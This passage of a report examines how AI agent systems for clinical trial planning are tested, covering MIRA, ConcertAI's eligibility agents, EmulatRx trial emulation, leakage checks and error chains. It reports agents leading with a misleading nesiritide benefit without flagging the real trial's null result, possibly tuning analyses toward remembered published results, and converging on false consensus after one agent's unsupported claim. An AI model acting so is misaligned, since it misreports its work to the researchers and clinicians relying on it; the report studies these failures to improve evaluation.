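MIRA's planning instructions told it to cover painkillers and supportive measures, and the scoring counted any medicine missing from the order list as not given. A physician who expected the ward team to add paracetamol later would lose the point. MIRA also did better on some more important treatments, such as antibiotics for urinary infections (78% against 22%). But painkillers made up most of the gap between 81% and 46%, which a reader would probably not guess from those two figures alone.

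Scoring answers against guidelines can also be circular. Nature Asia notes that AMIE's test cases were designed to reflect British guidelines, which were also the benchmark for the answers, and one of AMIE's two agents is there to consult guidelines. Guidelines change too, which can make reference answers outdated. The reference answer to Wu and colleagues' first case stops the ulcer medicine, but current guidelines recommend continuing it, so they had to accept both answers.

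Recorded decisions, such as past prescriptions or the eligibility criteria of earlier trials, are plentiful, but scoring simulated specialists against them rewards imitation, including imitation of insurers' rules, local habits and mistakes. MIRA's developers say that the tests in their hospital records are only one of many valid routes to a diagnosis. The median board-certified physician in their study left out 71% of the blood tests on record, while MIRA left out 50%. Neither figure is good evidence of poor care, because hospitals often run standard panels on everybody. The records also limit what a better doctor could achieve, because the simulation had no result to return when MIRA requested a test that the original doctors had not ordered.

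Expert panels can judge questions that no guideline covers, which makes them the natural standard for trial design. But experts also reward clear writing and familiar ideas. Four clinicians rated how well Wu and colleagues' AI teams explained their reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The Mistral-Small team scored 3.3 in the first case, where it gave no reasons for its choices, and 5.0 in the stent case, where it arranged the plan into before, during and after surgery. Those ratings measured explanation, as intended, but a panel rating overall quality could easily reward layout in the same way without noticing.

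Later outcomes are the closest measure of what the company cares about, but a good decision can still turn out badly. If one adviser's trials succeed 60% of the time and another's succeed 40% of the time, then after one trial each, the worse adviser will be ahead 16% of the time and tied 48% of the time. Outcomes are also known only for the option that somebody chose. They are most useful when there are many completed trials to compare with. EmulatRx takes this approach for a system that includes a clinician agent.

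The heart-failure company can choose the standard that suits each question. Guidelines suit factual questions, such as which daily tablets cardiologists recommend. Independent experts suit questions of judgement, such as whether to enrol patients with poor kidney function. Recorded decisions are best for describing current practice, and outcomes are best for scoring forecasts.

### ConcertAI's eligibility agents

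The published test closest to the heart-failure company's enrolment question comes from ConcertAI, which sells cancer data and software. Its system uses three agents to review the draft eligibility criteria for a cancer trial. One searches a public registry for similar trials by competitors, giving extra weight to those with the same disease and biomarker (a measurable feature of the tumour, such as a mutation). Another compares the criteria with treatment in routine care. The third looks for recently approved therapies whose use is rising. The system then merges their recommendations for each criterion.

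One strength of these agents is that each uses different evidence, so their disagreements could be informative. In a lung cancer example, the routine-care agent found that about 60% of patients with a particular mutation received osimertinib first. The new-therapies agent found that use of another drug, amivantamab, was growing by about 40% a year, and recommended that the trial accept patients who had already taken it. A planner who looked only at current treatment could have missed this trend.

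ConcertAI tested the system on 30 trials in lung, breast and colorectal cancer. Two clinical scientists, each with more than five years' experience, independently rated the outputs from 1 to 5. Agreement between agents and scientists was 95% (range 93% to 98%). The company had set a pass mark of 0.80 for this score in advance. The competitor agent matched the disease and biomarker correctly in 26 of 30 evaluations (87%).

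Setting the pass mark beforehand was good practice, and independent ratings are better than joint ones. But 30 evaluations leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 30 is roughly 70% to 95%, so the agent might pick the wrong kind of trial anywhere from about 5% to 30% of the time. Those errors matter because all of the agent's output about competitors depends on finding the right trials.

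The 95% agreement is harder to interpret because the scientists rated recommendations that were already in front of them, and people find it much easier to accept a reasonable suggestion than to come up with it themselves. In one of ConcertAI's real examples, the agent proposes lowering the minimum kidney function from 45 to 40 millilitres a minute. A scientist who reads this may well think it sensible and give it a 4, but if someone had asked her beforehand which criterion to relax, she might have chosen the age limit. Her rating would count as agreement, although she and the agent would have designed different trials. The ratings also give little information about omissions, because raters can easily overlook a recommendation that the agent never made.

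ConcertAI's abstract does not report how often the two scientists agreed with each other or how the company converted the 1–5 ratings into an agreement score. The questions were probably easy if the scientists agreed on 96% of recommendations, but if they agreed on only 70%, it would be hard to explain how an agent could agree with them 95% of the time. The company also evaluated its own product and does not say whether the scientists were its employees.

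Another problem is that ConcertAI's recommendations to relax limits on blood counts, kidney function and general fitness came from patterns in competitors' trials, and the company describes them as consistent with those same trials. Competitors may have copied their limits from one another. If so, the agents could help a company match common practice, but not discover that common practice excludes patients for no good reason. ConcertAI presents the suggestions as opportunities for a team to consider, which is about as much as this evidence supports. Enrolment and safety data would be needed to show that the relaxed limits bring in more patients without harming them.

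### Simulated patients

Some developers also simulate patients so they can test an agent without real records. SynthAgent, which simulates people with obesity and mental illness, shows how hard it is to judge whether simulated patients are realistic. After its agents draft a patient profile, one agent looks for contradictions and another corrects them.

Aghaee and colleagues produced their 120 profiles by giving the same 30 patient outlines to four versions of the system, each built on a different model. The judge, GPT-4o, started each profile at 100 points and deducted some for each fault. The versions built on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged about 76 points, the Gemini 2.5 Pro version averaged 71, and the DeepSeek-R1 version averaged 68.

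Among the separate parts of the profile, medical history scored between 96 and 100 for every model, but daily habits scored only 43 to 62, laboratory values 52 to 61, and treatments 65 to 80. A company studying missed tablets needs the parts that scored lower. The agent that picked matching examples could also choose from only 20 of the 70,000 claims histories and ten survey participants. Twenty histories can't represent the range of ways people take or stop taking their medicines.

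A judge that reads one profile at a time also can't detect an unrealistic population. Suppose a system produced 100 believable patients with heart failure, 95 of whom took every tablet. Every profile could earn full marks, yet the group would be useless for planning the weekly tablet. Aghaee and colleagues found that Claude's profiles were the most diverse, but a diverse group can still have the wrong proportions. They acknowledge that they checked internal quality and diversity, not whether the patients match real ones. A better test would compare the simulated group with real patients whose data the system had never used, on age, diagnoses, refills and admissions, including how these vary together. Clinicians could also try to pick out the simulated profiles from a mixture of real and simulated ones.

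MIRA's simulated patients answer from real medical histories and are instructed to deny any symptom the history doesn't mention. If the original doctor forgot to record a symptom, the simulated patient will therefore deny it, even though the real patient had it.

### A test plan for the heart-failure company

The company could begin with 60 planning questions like those it expects to ask, such as which of four enrolment rules to use for a given patient group. Eight practising cardiologists from different kinds of hospitals, with no stake in the product, would each answer every question alone, using the same data as the agents. They would have to answer before seeing any of the agents' output, which avoids the main weakness of ConcertAI's test. The single stepwise agent and the full team of agents would answer the same questions.

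An editor then gives all the answers the same format and length and removes anything that identifies the writer. A second group of specialists ranks the answers without knowing which came from people. They should also mark any recommendation they consider dangerous, because an agent with a good average might still give disastrous advice on three questions out of 60.

The company should compare an agent's agreement with real specialists to the specialists' agreement with one another. Suppose that on one question five of the eight cardiologists choose rule A and three choose rule B. Of the 28 possible pairs of cardiologists, 13 agree, or 46%. An agent that chooses A agrees with 63% of the cardiologists, and one that chooses B agrees with 38%. If the company had declared A the right answer, it would have marked three experienced cardiologists wrong. Calculating both kinds of agreement across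 all 60 questions is fairer. An agent whose agreement with the cardiologists is close to their agreement with one another is behaving like a member of the group. An agent well above that level is probably giving the majority view each time, which is useful but adds little on questions where the majority is wrong. With 60 questions, an agreement rate near 55% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, so small differences between the single agent and the team won't be meaningful.

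Each agent should answer every question perhaps 20 times, with the options reordered and the wording slightly changed. If it recommends A in 13 runs and B in seven, the medical director should see that split rather than the answer from a single run. The cardiologists can answer ten of the questions again a month later, since people are also inconsistent.

Subgroup tests need more cases than developers tend to use. MIRA's developers took 80 cases and changed how the simulated patient behaved. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 94% to 92% when the patient was very anxious, 89% when the patient spoke only German, 88% when the patient spoke only French, and 84% when the patient claimed a different sex from the one on record. The Decoder reports that performance held steady for the anxious patients and the two languages, and none of the falls was statistically significant after a correction for making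 six comparisons. But the interval for the fall was 2.5 to 17.5 points when the claimed sex differed from the record and 0 to 12.5 points for French, so 80 cases were too few to show that the agent was robust.

The company should test the heart-failure agents by changing one fact at a time. Changing a patient group's average age from 62 to 82, or adding kidney disease, should change the advice on enrolment. Changing the insurer should change the coverage agent's answer but not the cardiologist agent's clinical assessment. The company also needs separate results for women, very old people and people with poor insurance, with enough questions about each group to detect meaningful differences.

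The most demanding test is to predict a change in practice before it happens. The company should seal a set of dated forecasts now, such as the probability that more than a given share of patients leaving hospital will receive a certain drug by the end of 2027, or that a named insurer will add step therapy. Past changes make a poor test because the model's training data may describe them. If an agent is given data up to 2019 and "predicts" the arrival of SGLT2 inhibitors in heart failure, it may be repeating later reports from its training data.

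The forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The agents have to beat both the eight cardiologists and a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend will continue. The simple rule is often hard to beat, and if the agents can't beat it, the company could plan its trial without them, using a spreadsheet and a few good cardiologists.

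## Testing predicted treatment effects against completed trials

A simulated cardiologist could forecast changes in practice better than real cardiologists and still be wrong about whether a drug works, because cardiologists can share a mistaken belief. In the 1980s, many of them gave drugs such as flecainide to heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The drugs steadied the heartbeat, but in a randomised trial more patients died on them than on placebo. An agent that perfectly imitated the cardiologists of 1988 would have recommended these drugs, and a panel of those cardiologists would have rated its advice highly.

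So the heart-failure company needs a different test for claims about treatment effects. It can have the system estimate the effect of an existing treatment from routine records, then compare the estimate with the result of a completed randomised trial on the same question.

### Copying a trial in patient records

The usual method is target trial emulation, estimating from real-world data what a specified randomised trial would have found. According to Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Target trial emulation studies in oncology*, Hernán and Robins proposed it in 2016. Analysts write a protocol with seven components for the trial they would ideally run, then copy each component as closely as the data allow. The table does this for an invented question about whether patients discharged after a heart failure admission do better if they start an SGLT2 inhibitor within 30 days.

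| Component | In the trial | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults leaving hospital who have never taken the drug | The same, using only data from before follow-up starts |
| Treatment strategies | Start the drug within 30 days, or do not | A first pharmacy fill within 30 days, or none |
| Assignment | Random | Doctors and patients chose, so analysts must adjust for differences between the groups |
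| Start of follow-up | The day of randomisation | A day that both groups reach in the same way |
| Outcome | Death or readmission within 12 months | Death records and hospital bills |
| Causal contrast | The effect of being assigned the drug, or of taking it throughout | The effect of starting it; the effect of taking it needs refill data, with all their gaps |
| Analysis | A comparison of the two groups | The same comparison after adjustment, planned before anyone sees the outcomes |

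It is easy to start follow-up at the wrong time, which can make a useless drug appear to save lives. In a hypothetical example, a drug has no effect, and 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first 30 days after discharge, before they could collect it. Half of the other 900 collect it on day 30, and 10% of each half die later. If follow-up starts at discharge, all 100 early deaths count in the untreated group, so its death rate is 145 out of 550, or 26%, against 10% in the treated group. This is called immortal time bias because the treated patients could not have died before they started treatment. Starting follow-up on day 30 for everyone still alive gives 10% in both groups, but the result applies only to patients who survive the first month.

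*High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer's disease drug repurposing with real-world data* describes emulated trials of thousands of drugs in people with mild memory problems. Follow-up began when a patient was first prescribed the drug under study. Eligible patients had at least a year of earlier records and no dementia diagnosis in the previous five years. Rules like these are simple enough for an agent to apply consistently to thousands of drugs, which is a good argument for automating them.

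### Confounding by indication

Records can't reproduce a trial's random assignment of treatment, so every emulation based on them is open to confounding by indication. The following example uses an invented group of 1,000 patients with heart failure.

| Group | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (400) | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
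| Mild (600) | 200 | 10 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The bottom row makes the treatment look harmful, yet treated patients did better in both the severe and the mild group. The totals mislead because doctors treated three quarters of the severe patients and only a third of the mild ones. Analysts can correct for this by standardising, which means working out what would have happened if the whole population had received each option:

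treated: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

untreated: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%.

The treatment now appears to prevent seven deaths per 100 patients. Without severity records, the system could have reported only the 20% and the 16%, and the company might have dropped a useful drug.

But the corrected answer can be wrong too. Suppose some of these patients are frail, the records don't show it, and doctors tend to avoid giving frail patients a demanding treatment. In both severity groups, a quarter of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients are frail. The next table splits the same patients and deaths by frailty.

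| Group | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and frail | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Severe, not frail | 45 of 225 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Mild and frail | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Mild, not frail | 0 of 150 | 0 of 200 |

The treatment has no effect in any row. Standardised for both severity and frailty, the death rate is 18% with or without it. The data on these 1,000 patients therefore show an apparent harm of four percentage points, then a benefit of seven, then no effect, depending only on which patient characteristics were recorded. No calculation on the first table could have revealed this, because its data fit a useful drug and a useless one equally well.

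Analysts can at least state how strong a hidden factor would have to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (a ratio below 1 is turned upside down first), the E-value is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Here the risk ratio is 15 ÷ 22 = 0.68, which inverts to 1.47, so the E-value is about 2.3. A hidden factor could explain the whole benefit if it were linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 2.3 each, or if a stronger link to one made up for a weaker link to the other. Frailty could easily have links that strong in heart failure. Of the 54 cancer emulations that Tan and colleagues reviewed, 50 mentioned possible unmeasured confounders without calculating an E-value, and only four calculated one.

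### How EmulatRx works

EmulatRx is the best-documented attempt to have agents emulate a trial. Its developers at Weill Cornell Medicine first described it as TrialGenie in a preprint (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and published the final paper in *Nature Communications* in July 2026. The two versions used different data, so a result from one is not evidence about the other.

Both have five agents. In the preprint, a Supervisor takes the user's question and decides when the work starts and ends. A Trialist finds similar trials in the public registry and the medical literature, extracts their eligibility criteria, treatments and outcomes, and translates these into standard medical codes. An Informatician turns each criterion into a block of a database query and assembles a table with one row per patient. A Clinician searches the literature and lists the characteristics to adjust for. A Statistician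 then runs the analysis and writes a report, which the Clinician reviews.

The agents can also return to an earlier step. If many patients lack a lactate test, for example, the Informatician agent queries the Clinician agent about whether another blood measurement could replace it. Such substitutions are often sensible, but each one makes the emulation less like the original trial, so a reviewer should see the full list.

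The Statistician can choose propensity score matching, weighting or no adjustment. Matching uses recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's chance of receiving the treatment, then pairs treated patients with untreated ones who had a similar chance. To analyse the outcome, the Statistician usually picks a Cox model, which produces a hazard ratio, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

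If the overall result isn't significant, the Statistician can ask the Clinician for ways to split the patients and look for a benefit in a subgroup. Li and colleagues stop the search after several failures to limit chance findings. Even so, four splits produce eight subgroups, and if the eight tests were independent, a drug with no effect would show at least one significant result at the 5% level about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%).

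### What the preprint found

Li and colleagues tested the agents separately, using four language models. With GPT-4o, the strongest model, the Trialist found 42 of the 43 medical concepts in five trials. The queries were harder, and GPT-4o made 12 errors across the five trials, while the other three models made between 47 and 59 each. Seven of GPT-4o's errors were in syntax, which people usually notice because the query fails to run. Four linked a criterion to the wrong medical code, and one left out a concept. A query with either of these kinds of error can return a normal-looking table of the wrong patients.

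For the Statistician, they simulated 1,000 patients at a time with a known treatment effect.

| True hazard ratio | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.74 |
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 |
| 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.52–2.03 |
| 3.0 | 2.81 | 2.43–3.24 |

Li and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the agent reliably recovers the true treatment effect. In the first test, the confidence interval excludes the true value, and the agent underestimates a strong benefit. All four language models gave identical estimates because they all chose matching, so the test mostly evaluates the statistical software. The test was also easy. The simulation assigned treatment according to age and an organ-failure score, and the agent could see both, so no hidden factor, such as frailty, could bias its estimates.

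The more realistic test consisted of three case studies using MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital and intensive-care records. The agents ran on Phi-4, a smaller model.

| Treatment | Records | Hazard ratio | How the preprint interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesiritide for acute heart failure | 6,971 | 0.73 (0.63–0.84) | Possible benefit, consistent with existing evidence |
| Dialysis and similar treatment for severe kidney injury | 5,562 | 0.88, not significant | No clear effect, or too little data |
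| Hydrocortisone for septic shock | 1,153 | 1.20, not significant | Does not match the original trial |

The nesiritide result should worry the heart-failure company most. The trial that the agents copied, ASCEND-HF, compared nesiritide with placebo in about 7,000 patients. Results published in 2011 showed that the drug neither raised nor lowered the rate of death and readmission, and doctors largely stopped using it. The agents' report led with a figure that suggests a 27% reduction in risk, although their second method gave a 30-day hazard ratio of 0.98, close to no effect. The Clinician agent suggested some subgroup analyses and better matching on one blood measurement, but the preprint does not record it objecting that the real trial had found no benefit. Experts had nevertheless given the Phi-4 version of this agent 4.57 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

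Neither of the two emulations that can be compared with a specific trial reproduced that trial's result. A stronger model might have written better queries and detected the conflict, but its data would still have come only from patients whose doctors chose their treatment.

### What the final version adds

According to Weill Cornell Medicine, the final paper uses several large clinical databases and adds two chronic diseases, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, to the preprint's heart failure, septic shock and kidney injury. The system now searches free-text notes as well as coded fields. An expert can follow the agents' messages, pause the run, correct a decision or tell the system to reconsider, and the system learns from the corrections.

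The university reports that EmulatRx reproduced "many previously reported treatment effects" but gives no effect sizes and no count of failures, so "many" could mean 9 out of 10 or 9 out of 30. Anyone considering the system should count the failures in the paper's full list of emulated trials and check who chose the trials and when. They should also ask how often an expert stepped in. If someone who knew a trial's result corrected the agents until the estimate looked right, the match would be weak evidence of how the system performs on a question nobody has answered yet.

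Fei Wang, the senior author, says that randomised trials are still necessary and that the aim is to design them better. His team is developing the system commercially and says it first needs validation in other health systems. Both positions are reasonable, though marketing material is likely to be less cautious.

### How often emulations match trials

RCT-DUPLICATE, the largest effort by human analysts to compare emulations with trials, emulated 32 trials in US insurance claims and published its main results in 2023. The correlation between the emulated and randomised effects was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the analysts could copy closely with claims data, and 0.53 for the other 16. A company can therefore often tell in advance whether an emulation has a good chance of matching the trial's result by checking whether its data contain the trial's patients, treatments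 and outcomes.

A later paper, *Incorporating genetic data improves target trial emulations*, applies the RCT-DUPLICATE framework to four large trials in diabetes and irregular heartbeat, using a Finnish research database, and describes all four emulations as successful. Genetic data could help with confounding because a person's genes are fixed before a doctor chooses a drug. If treated patients have a higher inherited risk of heart disease than untreated ones, doctors probably chose whom to treat based on something related to that risk.

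In cancer, Tan and colleagues found ten pairs of an emulation and a matching trial. All ten emulated estimates fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval, and six pairs agreed on statistical significance. However, nine of the ten trials had found no significant difference between treatments. Predicting "no difference" every time, without using any patient data, would have matched nine trials on significance, three more than the emulations did. A hazard ratio of exactly 1 would also have fallen within nine of the ten intervals, one fewer than the emulated estimates.

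The measures of agreement are part of the problem. In one pair, the trial's hazard ratio was 0.61 and the emulation's was 1.11, which are effects in opposite directions. They still count as agreeing because the trial was small and its interval ran from 0.33 to 1.11. In another pair, the estimates were almost identical, at 0.72 and 0.71, but they count as disagreeing on significance because the emulation was less precise. A company testing its own system should compare the size of the effects and include many trials that found a clear benefit or a clear harm. It should also publish its plan first. Only one of the 54 emulations in the review was registered in advance, so readers can't know how many analyses were tried in the others.

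### Whether automation can help with missing information

Automation cannot adjust for a variable that nobody recorded. In the frailty example, an agent that wrote perfect queries and chose the best method would still report a benefit of seven points. *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation* holds that emulation cannot fully deal with confounding when treatment was not randomised, though it proposes a new framework for reducing the problem. Automation may even make the problem worse, because a team that can run 500 emulations in a week will produce many more wrong answers with narrow confidence intervals.

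Heart failure is a particularly hard case. Beta-blockers lengthen the lives of patients with a low ejection fraction in randomised trials, but trial emulations using routine records have found them neutral or harmful. Changing how the emulations adjusted for confounders did not help, even with a deep-learning method that worked well on partly simulated data in which every confounder was observed.

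The best reply comes from systems that try to measure more, such as TRIALSCOPE, built by researchers at Microsoft and the US hospital group Providence. It uses AI to extract information from free-text cancer records, fill in missing values, find patients who fit a trial and estimate the treatment's effect. RAPS quotes TRIALSCOPE's developers as saying they include a quality evaluation process designed for robustness and transparency. Healthcare Innovation's *How AI Is Opening Up the Use of Real-World Data* (2025) reports that Providence already uses the system to identify patients for trials, among other things.

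Reading the notes helps when a confounder is written down but not coded. In the invented example, the notes mention frailty for 80% of frail patients, whether or not they were treated. Adjusting for those mentions gives death rates of 17.3% and 19.3%, which shrinks the false benefit from seven points to two. Human reviewers could not read enough charts to do this on a large scale. However, the result depends on doctors recording frailty equally often in treated and untreated patients. If they mention it mainly to explain why they withheld a treatment, the adjustment can introduce a new error. No model can recover a doctor's observation that a patient looked unwell if the doctor did not write it down.

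Another approach is to measure the error and correct for it. *TrialCalibre* (2026) proposes agents for a method called BenchExCal, in which analysts first emulate a trial with a known result, then use the difference between the emulated and actual results to correct a second emulation, of a new use of the drug. In an invented example, the known trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80 and its emulation gave 0.90. If the second emulation gives 0.95, the simplest correction is 0.95 × 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.84. This assumes that doctors select patients in the same way for both uses, which is plausible for two similar groups with heart failure but much less so for a move from diabetes to heart failure. The proposed system is also still a concept, so its agents need testing.

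### When the system already knows the answer

An LLM can repeat the results of past trials from its training text, just as it can repeat past changes in practice. This is called leakage, and in a test on past trials it makes the LLM look better at predicting treatment effects than it is.

Leakage is harder to see in a system like EmulatRx, where statistical software calculates the effect but the language model still chooses what to adjust for, how to handle missing values and when to stop. In the preprint, when the Statistician agent gets an unexpected result, the Clinician agent searches the literature to see whether it fits established knowledge and may propose further adjustments. A good human researcher would do much the same, but if the literature includes the published trial, the agents can keep revising their analysis until it matches the trial's result. They couldn't do this for a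 new drug because there would be no published result to match.

*AUTOCT* (2025) uses agents to propose features that might predict whether a trial succeeds, and conventional machine learning to turn those features into a forecast. People can inspect a list of features more easily than a paragraph of reasoning. But they should check the date of every source, because a feature such as "strength of earlier evidence" may come from an article written after the trial's results came out.

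The heart-failure company could use four tests for leakage.

- **New trials.** Use trials that reported after the model's training data end, and block searches for anything later. If the system is right about 85% of older trials and 60% of new ones (invented), the second figure is the one to plan with.
- **Hidden identities.** Remove the trial's name, registry number and drug name, then ask the model which trial it is. If it can tell, the trial is not a fair test.
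- **Altered results.** Give the agent a made-up abstract that reverses a famous result. An agent reasoning from the evidence it was given should change its forecast or point out the conflict. One that repeats the real result without comment is relying on memory.
- **Shuffled treatments.** Randomly reassign the labels "treated" and "untreated" among the patients, so that any true effect disappears from the data. Across 100 shuffled datasets, about five should give a significant result by chance. If the system finds a benefit in 30 of them for a drug it knows to be effective, its choices are steering the analysis.

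The strongest test is again a sealed forecast, this time held by someone outside the company until the trial results are released. A recent example involves a system that simulates patients from DNA data, not care pathways. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials in July 2026, before the results were known. Five of the first six were correct, including the failure of a muscle-disease drug that Novartis's chief executive had expected to sell $5 billion a year. BioinvestGPT wrongly predicted success for pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, which lowers a fatty particle in the blood but did not reduce heart attacks and strokes in the trial.

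Remembered results can't explain those five correct forecasts, so they are better evidence than a much larger score on old trials. But six forecasts are still very few. Coin tosses would get at least five right 11% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 36% to almost 100%. Forty forecasts with 30 correct would narrow it to between 59% and 87%. The company should also define in advance what counts as correct, since a forecast such as "weak clinical benefit" is open to interpretation.

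### Redesigning a trial to please a predictor

If a system can predict whether a trial will succeed, developers will want to use it to test changes to the protocol. *ClinicalReTrial* (2026) automates this with agents that analyse a protocol, propose changes, score each version in a simulation and store what worked for the next round. The paper claims to be the first to treat trial design as a problem that AI can solve and a computer can verify. It reports that in several retrospective case studies, the proposed changes closely resembled ones that real trial teams had made independently.

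A search like this can catch obvious faults with little effort, such as a criterion that excludes nearly everybody. But "verify" is too strong a word, because the simulation checks a protocol only against the predictor's estimates, and the search will pick designs the predictor overrates as readily as designs that are better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agents try 50 versions of the heart-failure trial, each with a true 40% chance of success, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The best-scoring version will on average have a predicted chance of about 62%, although its true chance is still 40%.

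Even an accurate predictor can lead to a worse trial. The agents could raise the chance of success by comparing the weekly tablet with placebo instead of the daily tablets, by counting swollen ankles instead of readmissions, or by excluding everyone with kidney disease. Each change makes a positive result more likely but less informative for doctors and insurers. EmulatRx's preprint includes a related tool that calculates how much each eligibility rule changes the hazard ratio, averaged over many combinations of rules. The tool can help find rules that exclude patients for no reason, but a company could just as easily use it to keep the rules that make its drug look better.

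A design's resemblance to changes that real teams made is also weak evidence. Those teams may have been rescuing a failing trial, their changes may not have worked, and the language model may have been trained on reports of them. The company can protect itself by fixing the comparator, the main outcome and the groups it must include before the search begins. It should then score the winning design with a second predictor, built on different data, that the agents had no access to during the search.

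### What a successful emulation allows

If the company's system reproduces several known heart-failure trials in its own data, without leakage, the company may conclude that its records capture those patients and outcomes reasonably well. It can then use the data with more confidence for parts of the design that don't depend on the new treatment's effect, such as estimating the usual readmission rate. Suppose the company hopes to cut readmissions by a fifth. If 30% of patients are readmitted within a year, the trial needs roughly 880 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this reduction. If the true rate is 20%, it needs about 1,480, so a good estimate could keep the company from running a trial that is far too small.

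Emulations can also suggest who is missing from earlier trials. Orcutt and colleagues emulated cancer trials and sorted real patients by risk, according to Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy organisation. Low- and medium-risk patients had survival and treatment benefits similar to those in the trials, while high-risk patients tended to benefit less. Confounding may explain some of that difference, but it is a good reason to enrol enough high-risk patients in the next trial to test whether they benefit less.

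Emulation can't test the weekly tablet itself, because no patient has taken it in routine care. Records can show how people fare on the daily tablets, and the company may reasonably assume that a similar drug taken weekly has a similar effect, but it can't check that assumption or look for new side effects without giving the tablet to people. It needs a randomised trial to claim that the tablet works, or that it works better than the daily ones. It also needs one to establish any small effect, because hidden confounding can easily shift a hazard ratio by 10% or 20%, which is as large as the benefit of many useful heart drugs.

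The pressure sensor is even harder to assess from records. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* points out that systems such as TrialGenie and ClinicalReTrial were neither designed for device trials nor validated against their requirements, which include engineering performance and the time an operator needs to learn a procedure. Patients who receive an implant have lived long enough to get one, were fit enough for the procedure and usually have a specialist nearby, so they would probably do better than other patients even if the sensor were switched off. The company could avoid these problems by implanting the sensor in every participant and randomly choosing whose readings the doctors may see.

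## Finding errors inside the chain of agents

Comparing a system's estimates with completed trials can show that an estimate is wrong, but not which agent caused the error. Most planning questions also have no completed trial to compare with, so the company can judge only the finished report. That report is a poor guide because the last agent writes equally fluent prose whether the numbers it received are right or wrong. In the heart-failure example, a reviewer could have discovered the missing cash purchases only by checking what the adherence agent's query left out.

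### How small error rates add up

Suppose a run has twelve steps and each succeeds 98% of the time (an invented figure). If the steps are independent, the chance that all twelve succeed is

0.98¹² = 0.785,

or about 78%. More than one run in five therefore contains a faulty step, even though every agent would pass a test with a pass mark of 95%.

Steps are rarely independent, and the true share of fault-free runs can be lower or higher than 78%. It will be lower if the company measured the 98% by testing each agent alone on tidy inputs, because in a real run an agent often works from another agent's summary, with details missing. If that reduced reliability to 96% per step, only 61% of runs would be free of faults. The share will be higher if faults cluster in a few difficult questions. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and the tenth is hard, with 80.9%.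 The average is still 98%, but about 90% of runs are free of faults. On the hard questions, 92% of runs contain a fault. A question about a new kind of product is probably hard, so a good average on routine questions is weak evidence that the agents will answer it reliably.

One fault also makes others more likely. This doesn't change the 78%, since a run counts as spoiled from its first fault, but it makes spoiled runs harder to recognise. Agents that receive a wrong patient count will produce a sample size, a list of hospitals and a budget that all fit it, so checking whether the parts of the report agree won't reveal the error.

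Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, provide the most detailed measurements of errors inside the chain of agents. They ran six multi-agent designs on exam-style medical questions, some with images, and read a sample of the logs to define ten kinds of failure. An AI auditor then looked for those failures in 14,400 runs. In 16.6% of runs, an agent stated a finding that the case did not support, usually when first reading the case, and later agents often repeated it. In one run, an agent chose the right answer but described a specimen label in a pathology image as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and all the agents eventually agreed on a wrong answer.

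### Where errors arise

The table sorts errors by the point where they enter the chain, with invented examples from the heart-failure system.

| Where the error arises | Example | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The supervisor agent never asks why patients stopped their tablets | Part of the question has no query behind it | Ask a specialist to list the necessary steps beforehand, then compare |
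| Retrieval | The guideline agent uses an old edition | A citation has no date, or does not support the sentence | Open every source; put an old edition beside the current one and see which the agent picks |
| Coding of variables | The records agent counts any bill that mentions heart failure as an admission for it | The group is much larger than published figures suggest | Run the query on a few hundred patients whose charts clinicians have read |
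| Tool use | A query stops early and returns only the first 5,000 patients | Round numbers, retries or error messages in the log | Make the tool fail and see whether the agent stops |
| Hand-off | "No pharmacy record" becomes "no fills" | A number loses its date, unit or caveat between two messages | Compare what one agent sent with what the next one used |
| Agreement among agents | The simulated kidney specialist drops an objection without new evidence | Everyone agrees at the end, but no agent reopened the data | Compare the answers before and after the discussion |
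| Final weighting of goals | The supervisor agent ranks designs mainly by speed | The report names one best design and gives no weights | Vary the weights and see whether the ranking changes |

*VITAL* gives an example of an error for each of its four uses. In treatment-landscape analysis, an agent may map a variable to the wrong field. In site selection, an agent may continue without warning when information about a hospital is missing. If it treats a missing count of competing trials as zero, the hospital with the worst records can rank first. The experts interviewed for the framework described a related hand-off error, in which one agent reads the protocol correctly and another retrieves the right enrolment history, but the message between them omits the hospitals' current capacity.

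In enrolment rescue, for example, a system might correctly detect slow recruitment but attribute this to the hospitals when the eligibility criteria are too strict. The company might then pay to add more hospitals to the trial, which would turn away the same kinds of patients. Screening numbers help identify the cause, because strict criteria are a more likely explanation when hospitals screen many patients and reject most of them than when they screen very few.

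In trial design, every calculation can be correct while the recommendation depends on weights that nobody has seen. Suppose design A scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for sparing patients extra visits, while design B scores 6 and 9 (invented scores). If w is the weight on speed, the totals are

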